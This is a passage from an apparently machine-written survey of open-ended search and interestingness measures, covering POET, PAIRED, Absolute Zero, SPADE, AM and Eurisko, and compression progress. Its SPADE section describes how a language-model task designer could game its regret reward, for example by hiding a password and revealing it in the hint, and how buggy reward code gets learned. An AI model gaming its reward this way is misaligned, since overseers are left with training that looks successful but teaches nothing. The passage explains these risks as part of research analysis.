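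The researchers hoped for recognisable pictures, with good reason, because they generated images with the same kind of network as Picbreeder, whose users had evolved recognisable images. After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence across the classes was 88%, about the same as for real photographs, but most of the images were unrecognisable.

The images often contained something characteristic of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A classifier needs only features that distinguish one class from the others, so an image could score highly without the rest of the object. The classifier estimates p(class | image), how likely each class is given the image, but not p(image), how likely such an image is to occur at all. It can therefore assign very high confidence to images unlike anything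 in its training data.

Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving images for one class at a time led to the same result, so MAP-Elites was not the cause. The classifier agreed with people fairly well about similar images that people had selected on Picbreeder, where its top label was often related to the name the human breeder had given. It agreed with people badly about images selected because it gave them high scores. An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary candidates is thus a poor guide to its accuracy on the candidates that a search guided by it will find.

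Nguyen and colleagues also tried to make the evaluator harder to fool. They started with a smaller classifier for handwritten digits, adding the fooling images to its training data as a separate class, retraining it, and evolving new images against the result. After 15 rounds, the search could still produce images that fooled the classifier into 99.99% confidence. Retraining worked better on the photograph classifier, whose median confidence fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the new class. It had learned to detect how an image was made, so as an evaluator it would have rejected many good pictures along with the bad ones.

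Averaging the confidence of three different networks did not solve the problem either. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Bad starfish, acceptable art

The same experiments produced images that people liked. Some, including those of a bagel, a strawberry and a chain-link fence, resembled their class once a viewer knew what it was. Nguyen and colleagues entered images in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them.

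They took this as a sign that a classifier could help automate creativity, and their companion paper, *Innovation Engines*, develops the idea. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) describes an Innovation Engine as a search for diversity combined with a learned model that defines both the kinds and their quality. In the first versions, each class label was a kind, and the classifier's confidence was the measure of quality. A program can make far more of these selections than Picbreeder's visitors could.

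Mouret and Clune also report that, in this work, searching for all the classes together produced higher scores in each cell than searching for each class separately. An image bred for one class could be a good starting point for another. This is more evidence that a varied archive supplies stepping stones. But the score was the classifier's confidence, so the result does not show that the pictures were better.

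The images could fool the network and still be accepted as art because the museum did not judge whether they looked like their labels, such as "starfish". The network's confidence was a poor test of likeness, but it pushed the search towards a different pattern for each class, and people could then choose among the results. Acceptance at one competition is weak evidence of machine creativity, particularly without images bred another way for comparison. It does suggest that an unreliable evaluator does less harm when people make the final choice and a wrong label has no consequences.

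### Learning the descriptor

MAP-Elites can only fill the cells it starts with. Mouret and Clune concede that it therefore cannot, by definition, show open-ended evolution, in which new kinds of organism create new niches for others.

*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) describes a system that designs spaceships for arcade games and changes its own descriptor as it runs. It first searches for novel ships, then trains an autoencoder on them, which is a neural network that compresses each ship into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the original. The next search uses those numbers to measure how much ships differ, and the cycle repeats.

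With an autoencoder, the designer doesn't have to name the dimensions, but still decides how ships are represented, how far to compress them and which ships to train on first. The autoencoder keeps whatever helps it rebuild its examples, which may not be what a player would notice.

Asking people which results look alike is more direct. A person sees three ships and picks which of the first two is more like the third. A program can use many such answers to fit a descriptor that places similar ships close together. The designer has to decide whom to ask and which ships to show. The answers cover only ships that already exist, so the descriptor may be least reliable for the new kinds the search is supposed to find.

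The choice of descriptor matters more for some tasks than for others. Cully and colleagues repeated their recovery test in simulation with descriptors based on energy use, body tilt and other measurements, and none reduced the median speed by more than 17%. Using six measurements picked at random from a list of 63 reduced it by only about 4%. This is reassuring, although people who understood walking had compiled the list.

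The 1,000 class labels in the fooling experiments came from an existing data set of photographs, whose choice of classes determined how the search divided its cells. About 130 of the classes are dogs and cats, so a search that keeps one champion per class devotes over a tenth of its cells to them.

A learned descriptor also does not measure quality. Farmer (2026), in *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, had a language model write three sets of 1,000 recipes and compared their spread using another model's text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. Asking for 100 themes and then ten recipes on each gave 47% coverage, compared with 13% for asking for a recipe 1,000 times. Showing the model the titles of its earlier recipes gave 35%, and 78 responses in that set hit the length limit. Farmer did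 not measure quality, though other systems have a language model score both quality and diversity. Farmer also kept incomplete texts in the comparison, so a recipe that was cut off could still count towards diversity.

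## POET and other systems that generate their own problems

In all the searches described so far, a person set one problem and the program looked for solutions. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that also generates the problems. POET creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker by varying earlier courses, and trains walkers to cross them.

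### The minimal criterion

A program that varies obstacle courses at random will produce many that are trivial or impossible. POET rejects these with a minimal criterion, the kind of pass mark that Lehman and Stanley suggested adding to novelty search. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) found in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* that evolution stagnated both when the minimal criterion was extremely strict and when they relaxed it completely.

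*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) applied the criterion to both problems and solutions by evolving mazes alongside the robots that ran them. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. Without a behaviour descriptor or a novelty archive, a single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and robots that could solve them.

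Wang and colleagues see two weaknesses in this scheme. A robot that has solved a maze is under no pressure to solve it better. The program also deletes any maze that no current robot can solve, even if one of them could learn to solve it with a little training, so mazes get harder only by drift. POET addresses both weaknesses by training each walker on its own course and by accepting courses that no walker can finish yet.

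### How a run of POET works

A few numbers describe each course: the ranges of gap widths and stump heights, the size and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting its body or using its motors heavily. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

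POET starts with one untrained walker on flat ground. It trains every walker in every round, and at intervals it creates new courses and moves walkers between courses.

1. **Mutation.** A course can have offspring once its walker scores at least 200 on it. POET makes up to 512 altered copies of such courses, for example by widening the gaps by 0.4.
2. **Minimal criterion.** A copy of the parent course's walker tries each new course. POET discards the course unless the score is between 50 and 300.
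3. **Novelty.** POET ranks the remaining courses by their average distance from the five most similar courses, past or present. This is the novelty search formula, but it compares the numbers that describe the courses and not anyone's behaviour on them.
4. **Admission.** All current walkers try the most novel courses, and the best walker on each gets a copy there. If that copy finds the course too easy, POET rejects the course after all. Once there are 20 active courses, each newcomer displaces the oldest.
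5. **Optimisation.** For each course, POET runs 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts its weights towards the copies that did well. This method is an evolution strategy.
6. **Transfer.** Walkers from all the other courses try each course, both as they are and after one step of training there. If one of them beats the resident walker, a copy replaces it.

Suppose a walker handles narrow gaps well, and POET creates three offspring of its course, on which the walker scores 20, 140 and 310. POET rejects the first as too hard and the third as too easy. The second remains a candidate, although the walker is still well short of solving it.

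POET has no top-level objective, because nobody chose a course for the run to reach and the algorithm stores no such target. Within each course, though, it optimises walkers for a reward, so deception can trap it there, as it can trap any optimiser with an objective.

POET can escape a local optimum by transferring walkers between courses. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch, which worked but was slow. At iteration 400, POET created a similar course with small stumps and put a copy of the walker on it. The copy kept stumbling, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, it moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching walker. It eventually scored 349 there, whereas the crouching walker reached only 309 when Wang and colleagues trained it for 3,000 iterations without transfer.

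### Could one reach the hard courses directly?

Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had created and solved, and ran the same evolution strategy from scratch five times on each.

| Course | Best score in five direct runs | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | 230 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 | 230 |
| High stumps | 13.6 | 230 |
| Very large steps | 24.0 | 230 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 | 230 |

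These walkers typically learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

The second control, a fairer comparison, trained a walker on flat ground and then raised the obstacle settings step by step towards those of the target course, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. The control had five attempts at each of 18 courses. Wang and colleagues graded these by how many of three features they had: gaps at least twice as wide as in the standard hard version of the simulator, stumps at least 1.2 times as high, and ground at least 4.5 times as rough. The curriculum often solved courses with one of these features but failed on those with two or three.

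The comparison favours POET in two ways. The targets were all courses that POET had already solved, much as the Picbreeder experiment used pictures that its users had already found. The curriculum also got only as many optimisation steps as POET had spent on the target's line of ancestors. A full run trained walkers on up to 20 courses at once for about ten days on 256 processor cores, and most of that work went into other lines. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET is not guaranteed to reach any particular course.

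A third control avoids both problems by comparing whole runs. Ordinary runs of POET solved courses with all three features, but three further runs with transfer switched off solved none. So the variety of courses seems to matter mainly because walkers can carry skills from one course to another, as the family trees in MAP-Elites also suggested.

### Enhanced POET

The original POET measured a course's novelty by its gap widths and stump heights, so anyone using it for a different kind of problem would have to design a new measure. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with a measure that uses only the walkers' scores. Every current and archived walker tries each course. The program clips very high and very low scores, ranks the walkers and rescales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. Two courses are far apart if the walkers rank differently on them.

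In this example with three walkers, the rescaled ranks are in brackets:

| Course | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 280 (0.5) | 200 (0) | 120 (−0.5) |
| Gentle slope | 260 (0.5) | 170 (0) | 90 (−0.5) |
| Stumps | 70 (−0.5) | 130 (0) | 240 (0.5) |

The slope looks different from the flat course, but the walkers' ranks are the same on both, so the distance is 0. The distance from the flat course to the stumps is √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. Walker C might hold a leg in the air, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

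With the more general measure, POET needed about 82% more computation on the original kind of course to reach the same variety and difficulty as with the hand-made measure. In a separate test, a stricter transfer rule cut total computation by about a fifth. The rule required an incoming agent to beat the best of the current agent's five latest scores, both before and after the incoming agent's step of training. The share of replacement attempts that succeeded fell from 50% to 22% with no loss in the difficulty of the courses solved, so many of the original POET's transfers were probably due to luck.

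The general measure also allowed courses to be described more freely. Enhanced POET generates the ground with a compositional pattern-producing network, the kind of network that produces Picbreeder's images. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutation can make the network more complex without limit.

To compare the two versions, Wang and colleagues counted the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it meets the minimal criterion when tested against every walker the run has produced so far, and if some walker later solves it. The first condition excludes repeats of old challenges, and the second excludes impossible courses. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly after the halfway point.

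The count is a reasonable test of whether a run has stalled. It doesn't measure whether walkers are becoming more capable in general, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. When Wang and colleagues tested walkers on the first 80 courses of a run, those from later courses were specialists that had only limited success on earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the control experiments with 15 courses from early, middle and late stages of five runs. They added a second optimiser and a new curriculum that gradually raised flat ground into the shape of the target course. Both optimisers could solve early courses, with or without the curriculum, but not the late ones. This makes it less likely that one poor optimiser or one badly designed curriculum caused the first result.

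### Regret

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) criticise POET because its limits of 50 and 300 have to be set by hand and because it wastes computation on courses it then throws away. Their method, PAIRED, trains a network to design mazes. The network's reward is regret, the difference between the best achievable score in a maze and the learner's score.

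Nobody knows the best achievable score, so PAIRED trains a second learner, the antagonist, and uses its score instead:

regret = antagonist's score − learner's score

In practice, each learner makes several attempts, and the formula takes the antagonist's best score and the learner's average. If faster solutions score higher, some mazes might come out as follows:

| Maze | Antagonist's best | Learner's average | Regret |
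|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long detour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A designer rewarded for regret gets nothing for the maze with the walled-off goal, whereas one rewarded only for making the learner fail would be rewarded for it. The short detour scores higher than the long one, so the designer does best with the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve. As the learner improves, the designer has to find harder mazes.

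PAIRED's learners solved a hand-made labyrinth in 40% of trials and a large maze in 18%. Learners whose designer was rewarded simply for making them fail solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random mazes solved neither. Dennis and colleagues also compared PAIRED with their closest approximation to POET, which used populations of learners and of designers. Those designers were still rewarded for making learners fail, without POET's pass mark or novelty ranking, so the comparison provides little evidence about POET itself.

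Using the antagonist as a stand-in for the best possible player can make the regret estimate too low. If both learners fail in a difficult but solvable maze, the estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible maze.

### Learnability

Later methods estimated regret from one learner's own predictions or past scores, without an antagonist. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two such estimates on a simulated robot that had to find its way to a goal. Neither identified the levels that the robot could solve only sometimes. One gave slightly higher scores to levels where the robot already succeeded, and the other was so noisy that mastered levels often ranked alongside useful ones. True regret worked well where the researchers could compute it, so the fault lay in the estimates.

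They propose a simpler rule. If the learner solves a level with probability p, then

learnability = p(1 − p)

The score p(1 − p) multiplies the chance of a success to learn from, p, by the room for improvement, 1 − p. A level that the learner solves in 5 of 10 attempts scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum. A level that it solves in 9 of 10 attempts, or in only 1 of 10, scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Levels that it always or never solves score 0.

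Rutherford and colleagues' program repeatedly generates thousands of random levels and runs the learner on them. It keeps the most learnable levels and mixes them with new random ones for training. It outperformed the leading regret-based methods in all four domains they tested. The extra runs were practical because their simulators are very fast, but they would not be practical on a physical robot.

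The rule can score plain chance as highly as a skill the learner is acquiring. Guessing a coin toss has p = 0.5, so it keeps the maximum score forever. Learning progress, the recent change in success, would stay near zero for this task because the learner never gets better at it.

### Language models that set their own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to language models. One model both proposes coding puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. For example, to set a puzzle about outputs, the model writes a program and an input. A Python executor runs the program, discards the puzzle if the program produces an error, and otherwise records the output as the correct answer. The model then tries to predict that output and earns a reward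 of 1 if it is right.

As proposer, the same model earns nothing for puzzles it always or never solves, and 1 − p for the rest, where p is its success rate. Zhao and colleagues explain that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but their formula actually favours very hard ones:

| Solved, of 8 attempts | Learnability, p(1 − p) | *Absolute Zero* proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
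| 1 | 0.11 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Practice on these puzzles raised the average mathematics score of a general 7-billion-parameter model by 10.9 points and that of a code-specialised version by 15.2 points. The specialised version's combined average in coding and mathematics was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model trained on human-made problems. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. People wrote the tests and the models did not practise for them, so the gains can't be an artefact of the models setting themselves easy puzzles.

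Work from 2026 has changed both the tasks and the proposer's reward. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model invents optimisation problems, each with a mathematical formulation and a story describing it. The same model also has to recover the formulation from the story and write code to solve it. Conventional solver software supplies the reference answer. The model scored 90.3% across six benchmarks when the proposer also had to write working code for its own problems, and 87.1% when it didn't. The solver software can confirm the answer to a formulation, but not whether the story describes the formulation correctly.

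*CompassPlay* (2026) keeps the setup of *Absolute Zero* but no longer rewards the proposer for difficulty. Instead, it rewards tasks that would shift the model's weights in the same direction as practising a set of reference problems would. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two shifts, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The reference problems can be mathematical even though all the practice tasks are about code. An executor still checks every answer, but the reference set is close to a top-level objective because it stays fixed for the whole run and determines the score of every proposed task.

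### What the encoding can express

According to Wang and colleagues, the original POET stalled because its encoding ran out of new courses. It could vary only gaps, stumps, steps and roughness, each up to a fixed maximum. Enhanced POET can generate a much wider range of courses, but its network returns one height for each horizontal position, so it cannot produce tunnels or overhangs. The walker's body is also fixed, and every course rewards walking to the right. Wang and colleagues expect that even this version would eventually run out of courses the walker can physically cross. They attribute this limit to the domain and consider the algorithm itself arguably unbounded.

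Writing environments as program code is the obvious way to remove that limit. In OMNI-EPIC, foundation models write the code, and a model judge decides which environments are interesting enough to keep. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses no such judge. Its model writes complete practice environments in Python, including the rules for how each action changes the situation and the code that awards the reward, and adds a hint for each environment. The designer's reward is again a form of regret, but the model's score with the hint replaces the score of PAIRED's antagonist. If the model scores 0.7 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the designer earns the difference, 0.4.

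With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the best method that used a fixed set of environments by 5.3 points on average across eight benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found it critical to give the designer documents from a large text collection and a memory of earlier environments. They argue that a model without such material cannot pose challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors. So although code can express any computable environment, a model will write only some of them.

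This freedom also weakens the local check. In POET, people wrote the reward formula once, and no mutation could alter it. In SPADE, the model generates the reward code too, and the basic validation step checks only that the program is well formed and runs. The hint catches some bad environments. If the code rewards every action, for instance, the hint makes no difference and the designer earns nothing. But a designer could hide a random password in an environment and reveal it in the hint, which would produce the largest possible gap and teach the model nothing. Liu and colleagues include measures against such reward hacking in their training recipe, and the benchmark gains suggest that most of the practice was useful. Even so, reward code with a subtle mistake can run without errors, and the model will then learn whatever the mistake rewards.

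## Formulas for interestingness, from AM to compression progress

POET, PAIRED and the later methods choose tasks by how well they suit a learner's current ability, so a pointless puzzle of the right difficulty scores as high as an important one. A formula for interestingness would have to distinguish between them. Douglas Lenat made the best-known early attempt at such a formula in the 1970s with AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics by defining new concepts and looking for connections between them.

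### AM's rules for interesting mathematics

Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, explains that AM started with 115 concepts about sets, relations and data structures. It had no target theorem and couldn't prove theorems. It stored each concept as a form with 25 slots for a definition, examples, generalisations and so on. All it did was fill in slots, which often produced new concepts. Over 200 hand-written rules proposed these tasks, and each rule gave a reason for each task it proposed. The reasons together determined the task's numerical rating, and AM always worked on the highest-rated task.

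The rules led AM to numbers in a few steps:

1. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few.
2. According to one rule, if a test fails ten times as often as it succeeds, a weaker version might be more interesting.
3. AM therefore weakened its test for equality in several ways. One of the weaker tests asked only whether two sets had the same length, which is a first step towards the natural numbers.

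Lenat accounts for prime numbers in a similar way. A rule to invert interesting functions leads from multiplication to divisors, and a rule to look at extreme cases leads to the numbers with the fewest divisors.

In a couple of hours, AM defined about 300 new concepts, half of which were already well known. It also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation. Many of its other concepts were useless, such as an operation that tests whether two things are equal and inserts the answer, true or false, into a set.

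Lenat also had AM alternate between its top-rated task and a random one. This only halved AM's speed, about what one would expect if the random tasks contributed nothing. But it "totally destroys" AM's credibility with human users as a rational researcher. Much of AM's apparent intelligence therefore came from the order in which it did its tasks.

### Why AM ran dry

Lenat and Brown argue in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was limited because it could not discover new rules for the fields it uncovered. Rules written for sets guided it less and less as it moved into number theory.

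AM stored its concepts as small programs in the language LISP and made new ones by altering the code. In *EURISKO*, Lenat argues that this worked because LISP is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a useful concept often gives another useful one. For example, requiring both inputs of multiplication to be equal turns it into squaring. When Lenat applied the same kinds of changes to the rules themselves, the results were almost always useless or worse. If Lenat is right, AM's ratings deserve less credit, because many candidates were good before AM rated them.

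Lenat may also have put much of the mathematics into the rules. He suggested collecting such rules by working backwards from known discoveries, and a rule written to explain the discovery of primes will naturally lead to primes. He later acknowledged that AM's rules might merely encode known mathematics, though he strongly believed that they did not.

In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program AM as an example of research whose techniques are "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat's 243 listed rules corresponded to only about 150 pieces of code, some very large. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures. By the time Haase published *Discovery Systems* (1987), no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

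### Eurisko and the energy gun

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could modify its own rules as well as its concepts. In 1981 he entered it in the national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko's fleet won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982.

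The opponents had no reason to share Lenat's taste, so these wins are better evidence than AM's rediscoveries. But they don't show how much Lenat himself contributed. He had added 146 concepts about the game by hand, and the journalist George Johnson reports that Eurisko found its design principles "with some help from its inventor".

Eurisko kept two scores for energy guns, one of the game's weapons, and both started at 500. One measured how useful the concept had been to the program's search. It fell to 400 after Eurisko looked for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little. The other measured how useful the guns were on ships. It fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles, because a player could buy enough armour to make a ship invulnerable to them. AM had no test like these battles for its concepts.

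### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Lenat's rules depended on the kind of concept they were scoring. A more general approach is to score any experience by how badly the learner predicted it. If a model gives probability p to what it then observes, its error in bits is

error = −log₂ p

An event with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. A program that seeks out high prediction error will leave familiar places for unfamiliar ones, roughly as a curious person would.

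The standard counterexample is a television showing static. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, explain that a curious program of this kind gets stuck in front of it. If each pixel is black or white at random, even a perfect model can only give each colour a probability of 1/2, so every pixel always takes 1 bit to encode. The rest of the building becomes predictable, and the program's prediction error there falls towards zero. A better learner gets stuck sooner because it learns to predict everything else faster. Novelty search had a similar problem in the maze without an outer wall, where robots could earn a high score for differences that took no skill.

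Schmidhuber's remedy, which he developed from 1991 onwards, is to reward a fall in error instead of error itself. Learning progress is one such reward. Compression progress also counts the size of the model:

compression progress = (model + data) before learning − (model + data) after learning

Here "model" is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and "data" is the number of bits needed to describe everything the learner has seen, given that model.

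Suppose a learner studies 100 binary digits from each of four sources. It can already predict a row of zeros. Storing any new rule takes 20 bits, and storing digits it can predict perfectly takes none.

| Source | Bits before | Bits after | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0011 repeated | 100 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 80 |
| Coin tosses, each written twice | 100 | 20 + 50 = 70 | 30 |

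A learner rewarded for prediction error has no preference among the last three sources at first, but later it prefers the plain coin tosses. If it is rewarded for compression progress instead, it gets nothing from the zeros or the plain coin tosses, and it is rewarded for the doubled tosses only to the extent that they follow a rule. Once it has learned a source's rule, more digits from that source bring no reward, so it moves on.

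With only 20 digits of the repeating pattern, storing the rule would take as much space as it saves, so compression progress would be zero. Learning progress would still be positive because it doesn't count the space needed to store the rule.

Neither measure distinguishes a valuable skill from a trivial one that is equally easy to learn, so OMNI combines learning progress with a language model's judgement of what is interesting.

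### Open-endedness for an observer

These scores guide a learner from inside the search. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, apply similar ideas from outside, to define when a whole system counts as open-ended. An observer watches the system produce a sequence of artifacts and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E be the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output meets two conditions:

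- **Novel:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnable:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning, there will always be a later artifact that is even harder to predict, but seeing more of the past always makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

Static fails the novelty condition because once the observer has learned that every pixel is random, later pictures are no more surprising than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability condition because earlier channels give no information about the next one.

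Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs. An engineering student finds them both novel and learnable, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student.

A claim that a system is open-ended must therefore specify an observer and a time span. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent Google DeepMind trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, whose novelty levelled off after about a month. A person reading increasingly complex Wikipedia articles might find the series open-ended only until they begin to forget what they have read. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder to follow, which breaks the learnability condition.

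No finite record can prove that a system meets the unlimited version of the definition, because the novelty condition concerns artifacts that don't exist yet. The learnability condition is very strict, since a single artifact that makes the observer's predictions worse on average violates it.

The definition captures interestingness through the loss function ℓ, which determines what counts as an error, rather than through a separate term. An observer that predicts only the colour of each aircraft will ignore a new kind of wing. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix ℓ without knowledge of the system, because otherwise it could discard the artifacts, invent better ones and credit the system with them. But somebody still has to decide which features matter, as Lehman and Stanley did when they chose a behaviour descriptor for their robots.

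### Predicting future progress

A practical drawback of using compression progress in a search is that the learner can calculate the score only after it has done the learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress on something predicts future progress.

They consider every way of describing a string of digits as a model plus the details that the model leaves open. As the learner allows more complex models, the shortest total description sometimes drops, because a larger model has captured a new regularity. If the learner has tried models up to complexity t and the last drop came at complexity m, the stagnation length is t − m. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, for a string typed at random,

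chance of another drop ≈ 2^−(t − m)

up to a factor that depends on the string's length. Each additional bit of stagnation halves the chance.

A similar formula holds if the random typing produces a program that prints the string, but the expected gain is much larger. Suppose the best description so far takes 500 bits and the learner has tried models of up to 300 bits. If the description length drops again, it falls by about 2 bits on average for a randomly typed string and by about 100 for the output of a randomly typed program. Under a third assumption, which also penalises slow programs, the theory predicts almost no further progress.

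For a string of 1,000 digits, the factor that depends on length can shift the exponent by some unspecified multiple of 10. The formula is therefore informative only when the stagnation is much longer than that shift.

The theory also involves running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. These included about 2.3 billion programs in a minimal language called Brainfuck. In all three systems, the longer a string had gone without progress, the less progress it made afterward on average.

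They conclude that, other things being equal, the most promising object is the one on which progress was made most recently. In their theory, the size of past improvements hardly matters, whereas practical systems often rank tasks by the size of the latest improvement.

Lenat drew nearly the opposite lesson from experience. He observed that a developing field often appears to stagnate between bursts of discovery, and that a researcher who leaves as soon as progress levels off will make only superficial discoveries in many fields. Eurisko therefore kept a separate list of tasks for each topic and stayed with one topic for a while. The two views may suit different domains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that in structured domains such as biology or the weather, a long history of progress is a better guide than the most recent step. Their experiments used only the output of tiny programs,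 so they can't show which rule suits scientific research.

### Learning the formula from a textbook

A formula for interestingness can be found by search instead of written by hand. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, like AM, uses fixed rules to make new mathematical concepts and conjectures from old ones. Unlike AM, it can pass its conjectures to an automated prover. Its interestingness formula is a short Python program that scores each concept using features such as how many examples it has, and the system develops the high-scoring concepts further.

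A language model wrote variations on the most successful scoring programs over 64 rounds. In a version called EvoAbstract, it also collected useful pieces of code in a library for later rounds. For number theory, Tsoukalas and colleagues compiled 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. They judged a scoring program by how many of these it led the search to rediscover in 60 seconds. Their list for the finite field with 27 elements, a small closed number system, had 67 entries. The table gives average rediscoveries per run.

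| How the search scored concepts | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Fewest construction steps | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Five hand-written measures combined | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Best of 64 programs written by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| Evolved program, no library | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
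| Evolved program with library | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The evolved programs did best from every starting point, and by a wide margin from two of the three. The library made little difference in number theory and may have hurt results in the finite field, where the language model kept reusing the same pieces and stopped producing varied programs. Among the older formulas, simplicity alone beat the combination of all five.

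Starting from basic arithmetic, the search rediscovered powers and prime numbers. But by then it had accumulated so many other concepts that it could hardly build on the primes. The best programs also rated equality too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

The textbook list is the objective for the search over formulas, even though each formula then guides a search with no stated target. Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same list to select the programs and to grade them. Their results therefore show that a program can learn to steer towards the concepts in a particular textbook, but not that it would identify a good concept missing from the list, since finding one would not raise its score. Lenat's critics could only suspect that AM's rules encoded known mathematics, whereas Tsoukalas and colleagues openly rewarded programs for leading to it. Evidence from mathematicians'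 own choices also favours combined measures. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) finds that no single feature predicts these choices as well as a full profile does.

### Forged and honest data

Anyone with a copy of the learner and its data can check its compression progress by recomputing it. A positive score means that this learner found a regularity it had not used before. Whether that regularity holds in the world depends on where the data came from.

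Suppose the repeating digits in the earlier example are forged laboratory results, and the doubled coin tosses are real but noisy measurements. The forged data yields 80 bits of progress and the real data 30, so a learner that follows the formula will choose the forged data. Repeating the experiment would expose the false rule, because describing the new results with that rule would take many bits. This local check depends on the experiment, so a learner that studies only its own output never gets it.

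Hughes and colleagues' observer-based definition has the same gap. A novelist who keeps extending an invented history could satisfy it, as long as earlier chapters help readers predict later ones. Their first example is AlphaGo, which surprised expert Go players with moves they could then learn from. AlphaGo's victories showed separately that the moves were good, but the definition doesn't require victories.

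Even a system that produces only true results may produce useless ones, and Hughes and colleagues warn that exploring all of mathematics or all proteins may lead to obscure theorems and useless proteins. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) propose calling something interesting if it expands the range of things an agent can build from its existing parts. This definition comes closer to identifying stepping stones, but it covers usefulness only for the agent's own constructions. Eurisko's energy guns scored 400 out of 1,000 on a measure of that kind, and only simulated battles showed that they were a poor choice for a ship.

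## Language and vision models as judges of interestingness

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that learning progress is not enough to identify what is interesting. A robot could learn something from each slightly new arrangement of the same knives and forks, and so keep rearranging them forever without doing anything interesting. The paper argues that every hand-written formula for interestingness has similar flaws, and that a search rewarded by the formula will end up exploiting them. It uses a foundation model to judge interestingness instead. People often write about what they find interesting or dull, so a model trained on enough of that writing may have learned the difference even though nobody can define it.

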